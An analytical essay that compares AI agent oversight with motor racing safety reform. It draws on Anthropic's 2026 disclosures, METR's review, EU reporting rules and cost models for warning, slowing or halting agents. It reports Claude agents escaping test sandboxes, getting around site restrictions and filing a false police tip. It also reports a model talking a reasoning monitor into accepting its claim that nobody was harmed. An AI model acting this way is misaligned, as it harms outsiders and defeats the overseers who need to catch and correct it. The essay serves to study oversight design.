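Anthropic had already used a broad halt in the summer. After the July disclosure, it paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

The new classifier was one condition for restarting. When it flags an escape attempt, it stops the call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Going straight to a halt makes sense here because a false alarm wastes only one test run and no customer is waiting for the result.

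Anthropic lifted the pauses gradually. By the end of August, it had restarted both sets of hacking tests and most of the training, but it kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them by hand or a better classifier was ready.

In October, Anthropic responded more broadly by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Tests that don't need the live web can continue, so the suspension halted one activity and left the agents otherwise free to work. It doesn't cover everything in the disclosure, because it applies only to tests and Claude had also worked around site restrictions in internal use, as Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

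There is a good case for halting everything at first, because Anthropic had been reading only a sample of its evaluation transcripts and could not be sure which tests were safe. The halt was quick to impose and easy to reverse. It also protected outsiders, who had never agreed to take part in the tests, from further mistakes.

But the halt has a safety drawback too. Testing on the live web is one way Anthropic can see how Claude behaves on real sites. Without it, a customer may be the first to discover a new kind of persistence. The halt was also so broad partly because no milder intervention had come before it. Anthropic had no equivalent of double yellow flags for a test agent about to submit a form.

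A narrower response would have needed a different control for each kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Possible control | What the control needs |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a sensitive form | Hold submissions for review | A way to distinguish submissions from ordinary page requests |
| Exploiting a software flaw | Block requests that resemble attacks | A classifier that recognises attacks during normal browsing |
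| Reaching restricted data | Block attempts to get past the restriction | Knowledge of what each site allows visitors to see |
| Getting around limits on fetching pages | Enforce the limits on the network | A control outside the tool that the agent is using |

Holding form submissions is the simplest of these and would have stopped the Philadelphia tip. It would also produce false alarms, because many websites use forms for harmless searches. The other three behaviours can look like ordinary reading, so detecting them would require understanding what the site's owner permits.

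Anthropic could avoid part of the problem by testing on saved copies of websites with imitation forms, much like the isolation level in MI9. The agent's submissions would then never reach a police department. But copies become outdated, and a model that recognises an imitation may not behave as it would on the real site.

The August guidance already has a rule for individual tests. When an outside partner needs internet access to test an unreleased model, Anthropic works with the partner to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its declared scope. Applying the same rule to each internal evaluation would let the safer ones regain internet access first.

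"Reliably" is hard to establish from a few incidents. Anthropic checked its monitors against the three break-ins it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode classifiers | Would have blocked two of three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed Mythos 5, caught the others |

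A perfect score on three cases is weak evidence. A monitor that missed 63% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching three in a row:

> (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

By the same calculation, Anthropic would need about 300 independent test cases with no misses to be reasonably confident that the miss rate was below 1%. The cases would also have to include quieter behaviour, such as sending a form, because a monitor that detects break-ins may miss a false tip.

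Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has restored live access. It has said it is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, which would also help with internal use.

### METR's doubts about the monitoring

Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report in August, covering February to July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, as "low". The previous report had rated it "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The new report also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in a classifier for chemical and biological dangers.

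Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

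If METR is right, the risk may not stay low, because the models are becoming more capable. Better monitoring would then need to be in place before the models gain the capabilities that would raise the risk.

The review is limited as evidence because it was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so METR did not test the monitors itself. Outsiders cannot check the withheld examples. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and a veto would be more likely to hide criticism than to create it.

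Anthropic's findings support METR's concern. The monitors that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed its break-in because they accepted its claims that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Auto mode's classifier isn't given such reasoning, but it would still have missed one of the three break-ins. Human reviewers made a related mistake when automated monitors flagged faulty training environments. They sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use too long.

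Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from a model with hidden, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Its argument depends partly on such a model being very unlikely to exist.

Anthropic's feedback before publication led to small changes in METR's wording and method but not in its conclusions. Anthropic does not seem to have published a detailed reply to the criticism of its monitoring. METR has since completed a second review with much fuller access to Anthropic's data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That review concerned AI speeding up AI research, so it does not settle whether Anthropic would now notice a false tip any sooner.

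## Whether reform after accidents comes too late

Anthropic tightened its controls in 2026 after its agents had misbehaved, and motor racing has often changed its rules after a death. The obvious complaint is that both acted too late. For racing, this can be tested by checking when people first noticed the hazard and when a remedy first existed. If people had been warning about the hazard for years and another series already had a remedy, somebody could have acted sooner, but it is hard to blame anyone for the missing rule if nobody had noticed the hazard before the accident.

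### Four reforms and their dates

| Reform | An early warning | Remedy available | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety car | 1973: Roger Williamson dies at Zandvoort while the race continues | By 1973, on American ovals | Formula 1, 1993 |
| Speed control without a car | 1994: a driver narrowly misses a tractor at Suzuka | 1972 at Indianapolis, 2014 at Le Mans | Formula 1, 2015 |
| Head restraint | 1994: Roland Ratzenberger dies of a skull fracture at Imola | On sale by the early 1990s | NASCAR, 2001; Formula 1, 2003 |
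| Halo cockpit guard | 1974: Helmut Koinigg dies when his car goes under a barrier | None ready before tests in 2016 | Formula 1, 2018 |

Formula 1 took 20 years to write the safety car into its rules. It borrowed the idea in 1973 from American oval races, which were already gathering the cars behind a pace car after accidents, and added it to the rules in 1993. Until trials at the French and British races in 1992, it used safety cars only occasionally. Race control's mistake with the pace car in Canada in 1973 may explain some of the reluctance. Counting from the Indianapolis 500's pace car in 1911 would stretch the delay to 82 years and make the safety car look like the worst case of late reform. But 20 years is a fairer figure, because the 1911 car led the field to the start, and Indianapolis did not gather the cars behind one after accidents until 1979.

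It is harder to say when speed control without a safety car became available. Indianapolis had pacing lights in 1972, but drivers cheated them and the organisers gave up on them. Le Mans introduced slow zones in 2014, only months before Jules Bianchi's crash at Suzuka, so Formula 1 was hardly late by that measure. But Formula 1 had used software since 2009 to enforce a minimum time for reaching the pits behind a safety car, and the virtual safety car applies much the same calculation to the whole lap. Formula 1 therefore had most of the technology for about five years before using it to protect people working beside the track.

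A head restraint tethers the helmet so that the driver's head cannot whip forward in a crash and fracture the base of the skull. Robert Hubbard, an American biomechanics professor, developed one in the 1980s, but few drivers wore it. Dale Earnhardt, the most famous driver in the American stock car series NASCAR, had chosen not to, and he died of this kind of fracture at Daytona in February 2001. Three other drivers from NASCAR's national series had died in crashes during the previous nine months. NASCAR made head restraints compulsory in October 2001. Formula 1 followed in 2003, nine years after the same injury killed Ratzenberger.

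The halo, a titanium bar around and above the driver's head, is the weakest example of reform coming too late. In 2009 a loose wheel killed Henry Surtees in a Formula 2 race, and days later debris pierced Felipe Massa's helmet in Formula 1. The FIA considered canopies, visors and roll structures before choosing the halo. It justified the choice partly with a simulation based on 40 past incidents, in which the halo raised the driver's survival rate by 17%. Some drivers and teams objected that the halo was ugly or would make the car harder to escape.

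Romain Grosjean had been sceptical of the halo. At the 2020 Bahrain Grand Prix his car went through a barrier and caught fire, and the halo pushed the upper part of the barrier away from his head. Race control showed the red flag after 5.5 seconds, and medical crews arrived after 11. Speedcafe reported that Grosjean climbed out unaided after 27 seconds, delayed by a foot trapped under the brake pedal. One crash is not enough to show how much the halo helps on average, but Koinigg had died in a similar crash 46 years earlier. The FIA had introduced the halo mainly to protect drivers from wheels and debris, but it also protected him from a barrier.

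In the other three cases, writing the rule was the quick part. NASCAR took eight months to write its rule after Earnhardt's death. Six days after Bianchi's crash, teams were due to discuss speed limits in dangerous conditions, according to *Whiting wants to 'take the decision to slow down'*, and Formula 1 was testing the virtual safety car within a month. Most of the delay came earlier, when people knew of the danger but nobody with the power to act treated it as urgent.

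Four famous reforms are a biased sample, though, since each is well known partly because somebody died first. If a governing body removes a hazard in time, there is no accident to remember or to date in the table.

### The warnings before Suzuka

According to RaceFans, Martin Brundle warned of a crash like Bianchi's at the drivers' briefing before the 1994 Japanese Grand Prix. Brundle, then driving for McLaren, said the consequences would be serious if a car hit a recovery tractor.

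In the race, Gianni Morbidelli slid off in heavy rain at the Dunlop Curve (Turn 7). Marshals waved yellow flags and brought out a tractor. On the next lap, Brundle lost control in the same puddle and headed straight for the tractor. He turned the car enough to miss it but hit a marshal, breaking the marshal's leg. Twenty years later, again in the rain and with drivers left to judge their own speed, Bianchi lost control at the same corner one lap after another driver had.

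There were further warnings in between. Jackson (2022), in *After 25 years of warnings not heeded*, found two that Brundle gave as a television commentator:

- At Hockenheim in 1998, as a tractor lifted a car out of the gravel, he said that "one day someone is going to go underneath that tractor".
- At the Nürburgring in 2007, several cars slid off at one corner in a downpour and Vitantonio Liuzzi's car lightly touched a recovery truck. Brundle said it was crazy to send anyone out there before officials had neutralised the race.

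*The random nature of safety vehicles* describes how a recovery vehicle killed a marshal, Mark Robinson, at the 2013 Canadian Grand Prix. He was helping to remove a car after the race, so slowing the racing cars would not have saved him, but he still died during a recovery, a year before the Suzuka accident.

The organisers in 2014 also turned down a chance to reduce the risk. Two days before the race, Cooper's (2014) *Japanese GP promoter Honda vetoes Saturday race option* reported that Honda had refused to move it to Saturday to avoid the typhoon. Cooper's sources said Honda did not want to refund Sunday tickets. An earlier start on Sunday was still possible and would have left more daylight, since it was dark by 5:30 pm even in good weather. In Autosport's *Jules Bianchi accident*, the race director, Charlie Whiting, says he suggested starting before 3 pm and warned that there might otherwise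 be no race. The organisers refused. According to a separate Autosport article, Whiting could not insist because the commercial rights holder and the promoter set the start time.

Whiting called the start time "totally unconnected" to the crash. The investigating panel seems to have been less sure, since the FIA summary recommends starting races at least four hours before sunset or dusk. At Suzuka, that would have meant starting at about 1:30 pm. Forecasters expected heavy rain all day, so an earlier race might have been just as wet. Drivers would have had better light, but we can't know whether that would have prevented the crash.

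Whiting told reporters that a safety car had been unnecessary because the wreck was well away from the track (Cooper, 2014, *Whiting reveals FIA’s views on Bianchi’s accident*). "It's routine procedure," he said. He also said that officials had speed data from every car that passed the double yellow flags, and that some drivers "didn't slow down much" while others slowed a lot.

That partly answers a question the panel's summary left open. Bianchi was not alone in keeping up his speed, although Whiting would not say where he stood among the others. Officials could also have found the weakness in the flags without an accident. If they had compared drivers' speeds at earlier double yellows, they would probably have seen the same wide spread. None of those drivers had hit anything, so there was no investigation to prompt the comparison.

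### What 384 earlier incidents can prove

The panel defended race control by saying its actions were consistent with the handling of 384 incidents over the previous eight years. A long record like this sounds reassuring. Suppose that none of those incidents had caused a serious injury. As with Anthropic's monitor tests, the upper limit for the risk per incident, p, is the value that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

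> (1 − p)³⁸⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.8%

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If something has not happened in n independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The 384 incidents work out at 48 a year. At a risk of 0.8% each, that would mean one serious injury about every 2.7 years:

> 48 × 0.0078 ≈ 0.375 a year, and 1 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 2.7 years

This is an upper limit, and the real risk could have been far lower. Counting Bianchi's crash as the 385th incident gives a best estimate of 1 in 385, or about one serious injury every eight years. But officials could not have known from eight years without a serious injury which of these figures was closer to the truth. Formula 1 had an even longer record to rely on, as no driver had died from a Grand Prix crash since 1994.

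The assumption of a clean record may also be wrong. It is unclear from the FIA summary what the 384 incidents were, whether anyone was hurt in them or how many involved a recovery vehicle. The full report runs to 396 pages, but LawInSport's *Driver safety in Formula 1®* noted that the FIA had published only a two-page summary. Liuzzi's contact with the truck and Robinson's death both fall within the eight years. A list of every recovery should therefore include at least one collision and one death, but a list of only the cases in which officials chose double yellows over a safety car may include neither.

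At 19 races a year, 48 incidents is about 2.5 per race. That is plausible for the number of cars that needed recovering, but it is too many for the situation at Suzuka, with a crane in the run-off area of a fast corner on a soaked track. If only one incident in ten resembled it (an invented share), the relevant record shrinks to about 38 cases, and the upper limit becomes:

> 3 ÷ 38 ≈ 7.9%

The yearly limit would stay the same, because there would also be fewer such incidents. But a race director has to decide about the wreck on the track at that moment, and the 7.9% figure applies to that wreck. Whiting's appeal to routine procedure has this problem, because most of the routine cases were probably safer than the one he was dealing with.

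### The case for waiting

Some people in racing thought the sport should be slow to draw lessons, even from Suzuka. GPToday's *Questions being asked as Bianchi crash video emerges* reported that Derek Warwick, a former driver who had served as an FIA steward, called the crash "a one-off" and warned against kneejerk responses. He preferred to let Whiting and his team decide whether to send out the safety car when a recovery vehicle was on the track, rather than have a rule that always required it.

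Accidents do reveal combinations of circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Before Suzuka, apparently nobody knew that Marussia's brake software could stop the engine cut from working. The panel accepted that there might be more such surprises and proposed a review of the whole sport to look for gaps that an "unforeseen combination of circumstances" could turn into a serious accident.

Rules written early can also miss the real hazard. After Brundle's near miss in 1994, the FIA could have fitted skirts to recovery vehicles to stop cars sliding underneath, but the panel concluded 20 years later that skirts could not have prevented Bianchi's injuries. Formula 1 required a tether on each wheel from 1999, but loose wheels still killed marshals at the Italian Grand Prix in 2000 and the Australian Grand Prix in 2001. Formula 1 added a second tether in 2011 and a third in 2018.

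These are good reasons to expect an early rule to need correcting, but weaker reasons to have no rule. Brundle had predicted that a car would leave the track and hit a recovery vehicle, though nobody could have predicted the software fault, the path of the water and the exact position of the crane. A rule that slowed every car before such a vehicle went out would have worked without anyone knowing those details. The first wheel tethers failed at least twice, but they gave engineers something to improve.

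Warwick's suggestion of leaving the choice to race control also has a weakness, because more discretion would not have given Whiting's team an intermediate option between flags and a full safety car.

### The gap in the rule written after Suzuka

Waiting for an accident does not guarantee a good rule either. In October 2022 Formula 1 was back at Suzuka, again in heavy rain. Carlos Sainz crashed on the first lap, race control sent out the safety car 23 seconds later, and a crane went onto the track. Pierre Gasly, who had stopped in the pits, passed the crane at 189 km/h while driving alone to catch the queue behind the safety car.

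The FIA's *Report on the events involving the deployments of recovery vehicles* (2022) gives the timeline:

| Time after Sainz's crash | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Marshals show a yellow flag |
| 23 seconds | Race control deploys the safety car |
| 1 min 46 s | Marshals go onto the track |
| 2 min 6 s | The first crane goes onto the track |
| 2 min 20 s | Gasly leaves the pits |
| 2 min 29 s | The safety car and the queue reach the crash |
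| 3 min 27 s | Race control shows the red flag |
| 3 min 28 s | Gasly passes the crane at 189 km/h |

On a wet track in 2022, the reference time under a safety car was 50% longer than a normal dry lap. Gasly had been driving slowly with an advertising board caught on the front of his car, and he reached the pits 18 seconds behind the reference. That gap did not reset in the pits, so he could make up the 18 seconds on the next lap without triggering an alarm. If the reference lap took 140 seconds (a round figure), he could complete it in 122, which is about 15% faster on average, and he could go faster still on any one stretch.

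The loophole in the average limit therefore existed in a real race seven years after Formula 1 adopted the virtual safety car. The speed limit the panel had recommended for double yellow zones would have closed it.

Like the 2014 panel, the FIA found that officials had followed the procedures. It also found that Gasly drove recklessly. He had seen the crash on his first time past, and the flags required him to be ready to stop, and stewards penalised him. But other drivers were also going fast. The first 14 cars in the queue passed Sainz's car at 43 to 92 km/h, while the last three were still catching up and passed at 143 to 167 km/h, with the crane already there. Four of 18 drivers went past a crane at more than 140 km/h even though officials followed every procedure, so the procedures need changing.

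### Reform after a near miss

This time nobody was hurt. The FIA (2022) published its review 12 days after the race and said that in such conditions a recovery vehicle should not go out until every car is lined up behind the safety car. Brundle had been asking for much the same thing since the 1990s. From the next race, officials had to tell teams when a recovery vehicle was on the track, and teams had to tell their drivers. The FIA also planned a screen showing race control where every car was, including those in the pits, because nobody had noticed Gasly leaving them.

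The review also included a promise to require lower speeds in the sectors around an incident by the start of 2023. This supports dating the limit for double yellow zones to 2023. If that date is right, Formula 1 finally acted on the panel's recommendation less than a year after Gasly drove past a crane.

A near miss seems to have more effect if people can already picture how it might have ended. After Brundle's near miss in 1994, which also involved a broken leg, Formula 1 went on sending out tractors under yellow flags. The difference in 2022 was probably Bianchi's death. Drivers remembered it, his father publicly accused the sport of disrespecting his memory, and Gasly said he would have been killed if he had been two metres further left.

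The latest example came at the Qatar Grand Prix in November 2026. As the starting light sequence began, a marshal was still running along the pit wall beside the grid. The marshal's job was to wave a green flag behind the last car to confirm that everyone was in position, then wait there until the cars had gone. *FIA reinforces procedures after Qatar grid running marshal scare* (Noble, 2026) reported that race control spotted the marshal immediately and alerted officials at the track, but too late to act before the start. Sergio Perez, starting last, pulled away in a straight line, and nobody was hurt.

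Within two days Noble reported that the FIA had reviewed the incident with the circuit and reinforced the procedures. The reform was quick but small. The procedure already told the marshal to wait, so reinforcing it mostly means reminding people of a rule that one of them had just broken. Noble's report does not mention any change to the starting system. If another marshal forgets, race control may again see the danger too late to stop the start.

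### Reporting rules for AI agents

Racing could learn slowly because each accident did limited damage. A crash might kill a driver, a marshal or, in the worst cases, spectators. Reform came too late for them, but the sport had time to change its rules before the next crash.

Reforming after accidents may not work for AI agents, because copies of one model run at many companies at once and can all have the same flaw on the same day. Marussia's brake software was unique to its cars. If every team had used it, one fault would have disabled the engine cut on every car. The strongest argument for acting before a serious accident is that the first one might do too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn.

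The objection to early rules also applies to AI. When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, the draft focused on particular uses, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT then drew attention to general-purpose models, and legislators had to add a chapter on them before the Act passed in 2024. An early law on agents could similarly focus on the wrong things.

Reporting rules suffer less from this problem because they don't require anyone to predict the accident. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, from when the developer learns its model was involved.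 A similar duty for makers of high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems, in some cases until August 2028.

The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to: death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Under the same definition, a racing series would have had to report the marshal's broken leg in 1994, but not Liuzzi's contact with the truck, Gasly passing the crane or the marshal on the grid in Qatar. Much of what racing could have learned before Bianchi's crash would have gone unrecorded.

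A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident also does nothing to speed up detection. A company could take two months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and still report it on time.

International agreements are looser. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories, which include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, especially if they include near misses, because a developer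 that hears about another company's incident can check its own agents for the same behaviour.

### Would anyone see the accident?

Race control missed Bianchi's crash at first, although crashes are hard to miss. The impact destroyed the device on his car that should have sent an alert, one camera was facing the wrong way, and the tractor hid his car from another. Whiting was wondering why the marshals were taking so long when the clerk of the course passed on a message from the marshal post that a car had hit the tractor. Whiting estimated that the delay was probably no more than 20 seconds. Both electronic systems had failed, so race control learned of the crash from people who were standing a few metres away and had a link to race control.

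Usually nobody is watching an agent as it works. The person it harms may not know that an agent was involved, or may not notice the harm, as when a copy of a private file goes to a stranger. Often only the company running the agent has a full record, so others learn of the incident only if the company looks for it, recognises it and chooses to disclose it. The FIA also kept most of its report on Bianchi's crash private, but thousands of people had seen the race and everyone knew there was something to investigate.

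The damage an AI agent does is also harder to contain. Once a red flag has stopped the cars, they no longer endanger the marshals, but a password leaked by an agent stays leaked after the agent has stopped.

Poor visibility also makes a clean record less informative. If a monitor would notice only a share d of harmful runs, then n runs without an alert allow a true rate of up to about:

> 3 ÷ (n × d)

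Suppose a company has seen no alerts in 10,000 runs. With a perfect monitor, the rate of harmful runs is probably below 0.03%. If the monitor detects only one in ten harmful runs, that limit rises to 0.3%. A company running a million sessions a week could then have as many as 3,000 harmful ones every week, despite having seen no alerts in those 10,000 runs. In motor racing, a race with a missed crash would not stay on record as safe, because someone would eventually find the wreck.

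Agents have one advantage over racing cars: software can record every tool call, including the ones a monitor blocked, so a company can collect thousands of near misses without anyone being hurt. The FIA had speed data from every car under double yellows but looked closely at it only after Bianchi's crash. An AI company could count blocked attempts to delete data, use someone else's credentials or get around a restriction, and decide in advance how many should trigger a review or a tighter limit. The AI Act's reporting duty does not cover blocked attempts that caused no harm, so for now each company decides whether to count or disclose them.

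## How the cases compare, and when to warn, slow or halt an agent

Most racing signals apply to every driver on the track or at one part of it, while most agent monitors act on one agent at a time:

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | Who is affected | Is compliance enforced? | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow flags | Hazard on or beside the track | Marshals at the post | Drivers passing the hazard | No, stewards punish afterwards | Green flag after the hazard |
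| Virtual safety car | Double yellows needed and people may be in danger | Race director | All drivers | No, but software measures each car's pace | Message, then green lights |
| Safety car | Immediate physical danger to someone | Race director | All drivers | Partly, since a car blocks the way | Message, then racing from the start line |
| Red flag | Race cannot safely continue | Race director | All drivers | No, stewards punish afterwards | At least ten minutes' notice, then a restart |
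| Gradual filter in a simulator | Safety margin shrinking too fast | Software | One driver | Yes | Automatic |
| Reminder to a stuck agent | Evidence that the agent cannot proceed | Software | One agent | No | None needed |
| MI9 | Broken rule or drift | Software | One agent | Yes | Manual review, for planning only |
| AgentLTL | Call that would break a rule | Software | One agent | Yes, with an override at one level | Next acceptable call |
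| LEASH | Signs of likely failure | Software | One agent | Yes | None after handover |
| Auto mode | Risky or unauthorised call | A second model | One agent | Yes | Safer call or user approval |
| Anthropic's October suspension | Discovery of unintended actions | The company | All its internal evaluations | Yes | Once it trusts its monitoring |

Race officials slow everyone because a wreck endangers the drivers who reach it next. With AI agents, the danger usually comes from the agent itself, so restricting that agent alone is often enough. Both patterns have exceptions. A black flag removes a single driver, and Anthropic cut off all its evaluations because it could not yet tell which were safe.

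In motor racing, senior officials must order severe responses. Most agent monitors leave responses at every level to software because a person could rarely respond in time. People step in later to approve an action or lift a restriction. Software can also enforce a halt, whereas a red flag works only if drivers obey it.

Racing has more precise rules for lifting restrictions than most agent monitors do. To end a virtual safety car period, the FIA sends teams a message, and the lights turn green 10 to 15 seconds later. Drivers know that racing is about to resume but not exactly when, and they must still be within the speed limit when the lights change.

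### Choosing the cheapest level

A supervisor can compare the levels by their expected cost:

> expected cost = c + p × (1 − r) × H

- c is the cost of the response itself, such as lost time and unfinished work.
- p is the chance that the run will cause harm if nobody intervenes.
- r is the share of that harm the response prevents.
- H is the size of the harm, in the same units as c.

The best response has the lowest total. Both compliance and timing affect r. If an agent ignores a warning, or a halt arrives after the agent has sent the password, r is zero.

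Suppose the harm would cost 10,000 and the responses have these costs and effects (all invented for illustration):

| Response | c | r | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10,000p | Below 0.03% |
| Warning | 1 | 0.3 | 1 + 7,000p | 0.03% to 0.5% |
| Slowdown | 20 | 0.7 | 20 + 3,000p | 0.5% to 6.2% |
| Halt | 200 | 0.99 | 200 + 100p | Above 6.2% |

Each switching point is the extra cost of the stronger response divided by the extra harm it prevents. For a slowdown and a halt:

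> p = (200 − 20) ÷ ((0.99 − 0.7) × 10,000) = 180 ÷ 2,900 ≈ 6.2%

The ranges of p for a warning and a slowdown are wide, with the top of each at least 13 times the bottom, so a rough estimate of p is often good enough. The formula also gives no reason to go through the levels in order. If p jumps from 0.01% to 20%, the monitor should halt the agent without trying a warning first.

Some levels of intervention may not be worth having. If warnings prevent 2% of the harm, a warning beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.5%. A slowdown beats doing nothing once p is above about 0.29%, so a warning is never the best choice. With these costs, a warning has to prevent at least 3.5% of the harm to be useful. Munirathinam's requests that agents slow down had no measurable effect, so they would probably fall short of that.

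In some cases, a slowdown is never the best choice either. In a test run with no customer waiting, a halt might cost 5 instead of 200. It would then cost less than a slowdown at any level of risk, and less than a warning once p passed 0.06%. Anthropic is in roughly this situation with the classifier that ends a test run as soon as it detects an escape attempt.

The hardest number to find is r, especially for slowdowns, which developers have barely tested.

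### Stakes and reversibility

If H is 100 times larger, every switching point is 100 times lower, and a halt becomes the response with the lowest expected loss at a risk of 0.06%. The same degree of suspicion can therefore justify a warning for one action and a halt for another.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a way to sort actions before anything goes wrong. The organisation brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Its framework uses three factors:

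| Factor | Needs closer monitoring | Needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Sensitive personal or financial data, legal liability, health and safety, regulated work, critical code | Scheduling, summaries, writing a biography or CV |
| Reversibility | Payments, deleting or overwriting data, sending messages | Work in a test environment, and some actions through outside services |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Choosing and combining tools freely, memory between sessions, long planning | Fixed tools and workflows, memory of one session |

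These factors correspond fairly well to the terms in the formula. The stakes determine H, and wider affordances tend to raise p. Reversibility affects r, because a late response can still prevent most of the harm if the action can be undone. Otherwise, a late response has an r close to zero.

No single factor is enough to justify holding a call. Emailing a colleague the time of a meeting is as irreversible as sending a customer database to a stranger, but it can do little harm. Partnership on AI also cautions that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is another reason to concentrate it on actions that score highly on more than one factor.

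The risk of an action can change during a run. In Tallam's example, an agent that has read confidential material may be barred from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the session, even though sending would otherwise be allowed.

### What one flag is worth

A monitor's flag doesn't mean that a run is harmful. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it flags 90 harmful runs and 1,998 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged run is harmful is:

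> 90 ÷ (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%

With the costs above, a flag justifies slowing a run but not halting it. Slowing the run has an expected cost of about 149, compared with 204 for halting it and 303 for only warning the agent.

The slowdown also gives a second monitor time to check the run. If the second monitor is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, the possible results are:

| Result | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Chance of harm | Cheapest response |
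|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor raises no flag | 10 | 97,902 | 0.01% | None |
| First monitor flags, second not yet run | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | Slowdown |
| First monitor flags, second does not | 9 | 1,958 | 0.46% | Warning, narrowly |
| Both flag | 81 | 40 | 67% | Halt |

The monitor can therefore halt the run if the second check also raises a flag, or lift the slowdown and leave a warning in place if it finds nothing. Waiting for both flags, rather than halting on the first, would reduce the number of harmless runs stopped from 1,998 to 40, but nine more harmful runs would continue with only a warning.

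Real monitors are rarely independent. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the chance of harm after two flags would fall from 67% to 7.5%, barely enough to justify a halt. Auto mode's two stages, for example, share evidence because the second reviews the same input as the first, with a different final instruction.

A person may not be an independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 (5%), while they refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

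Monitors that use different evidence should be less likely to miss the same problems. As Anthropic points out, a classifier that sees only actions can catch an agent that hides its intentions, while a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can catch a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking steps.

For the most serious actions, even a run with no flags may be risky enough to justify slowing the agent. If the harm is valued at 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, a slowdown is worthwhile above a risk of about 0.005%, and a run with no flags has a risk of 0.01%. A monitor should therefore hold a command to delete a live database for review even when nothing looks wrong.

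It is also not always clear which flags are false. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three versions of a language model, each playing a different kind of reviewer, labeled 125 actions by programming agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but a company still has to decide how much risk it will accept before it can count its false alarms.

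### Alarm fatigue

Frequent false alarms also make people less likely to respond to real ones. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and over 80% need no action. In one survey covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led staff to silence or ignore alarms.

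*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. Not all alarm-related deaths are caused by alarm fatigue, so this figure doesn't show how many patients died because a nurse had stopped listening. But the alarms from the monitor in the example above would be less reliable than those from the hospital devices, since about 96% of its flags are false.

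Users of programming agents show similar habits. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, while auto mode's performance stayed steady. Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

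*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't show users what they were approving (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A better request would list the files the command would change.

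Asking less often does not solve the problem by itself. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance, including rules requiring the agent to ask before certain actions. This design blocked less overreach than either of the other designs, though only one of those differences was statistically reliable. Users saw fewer requests about overreaching actions but approved more of them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, users had personally approved 133.

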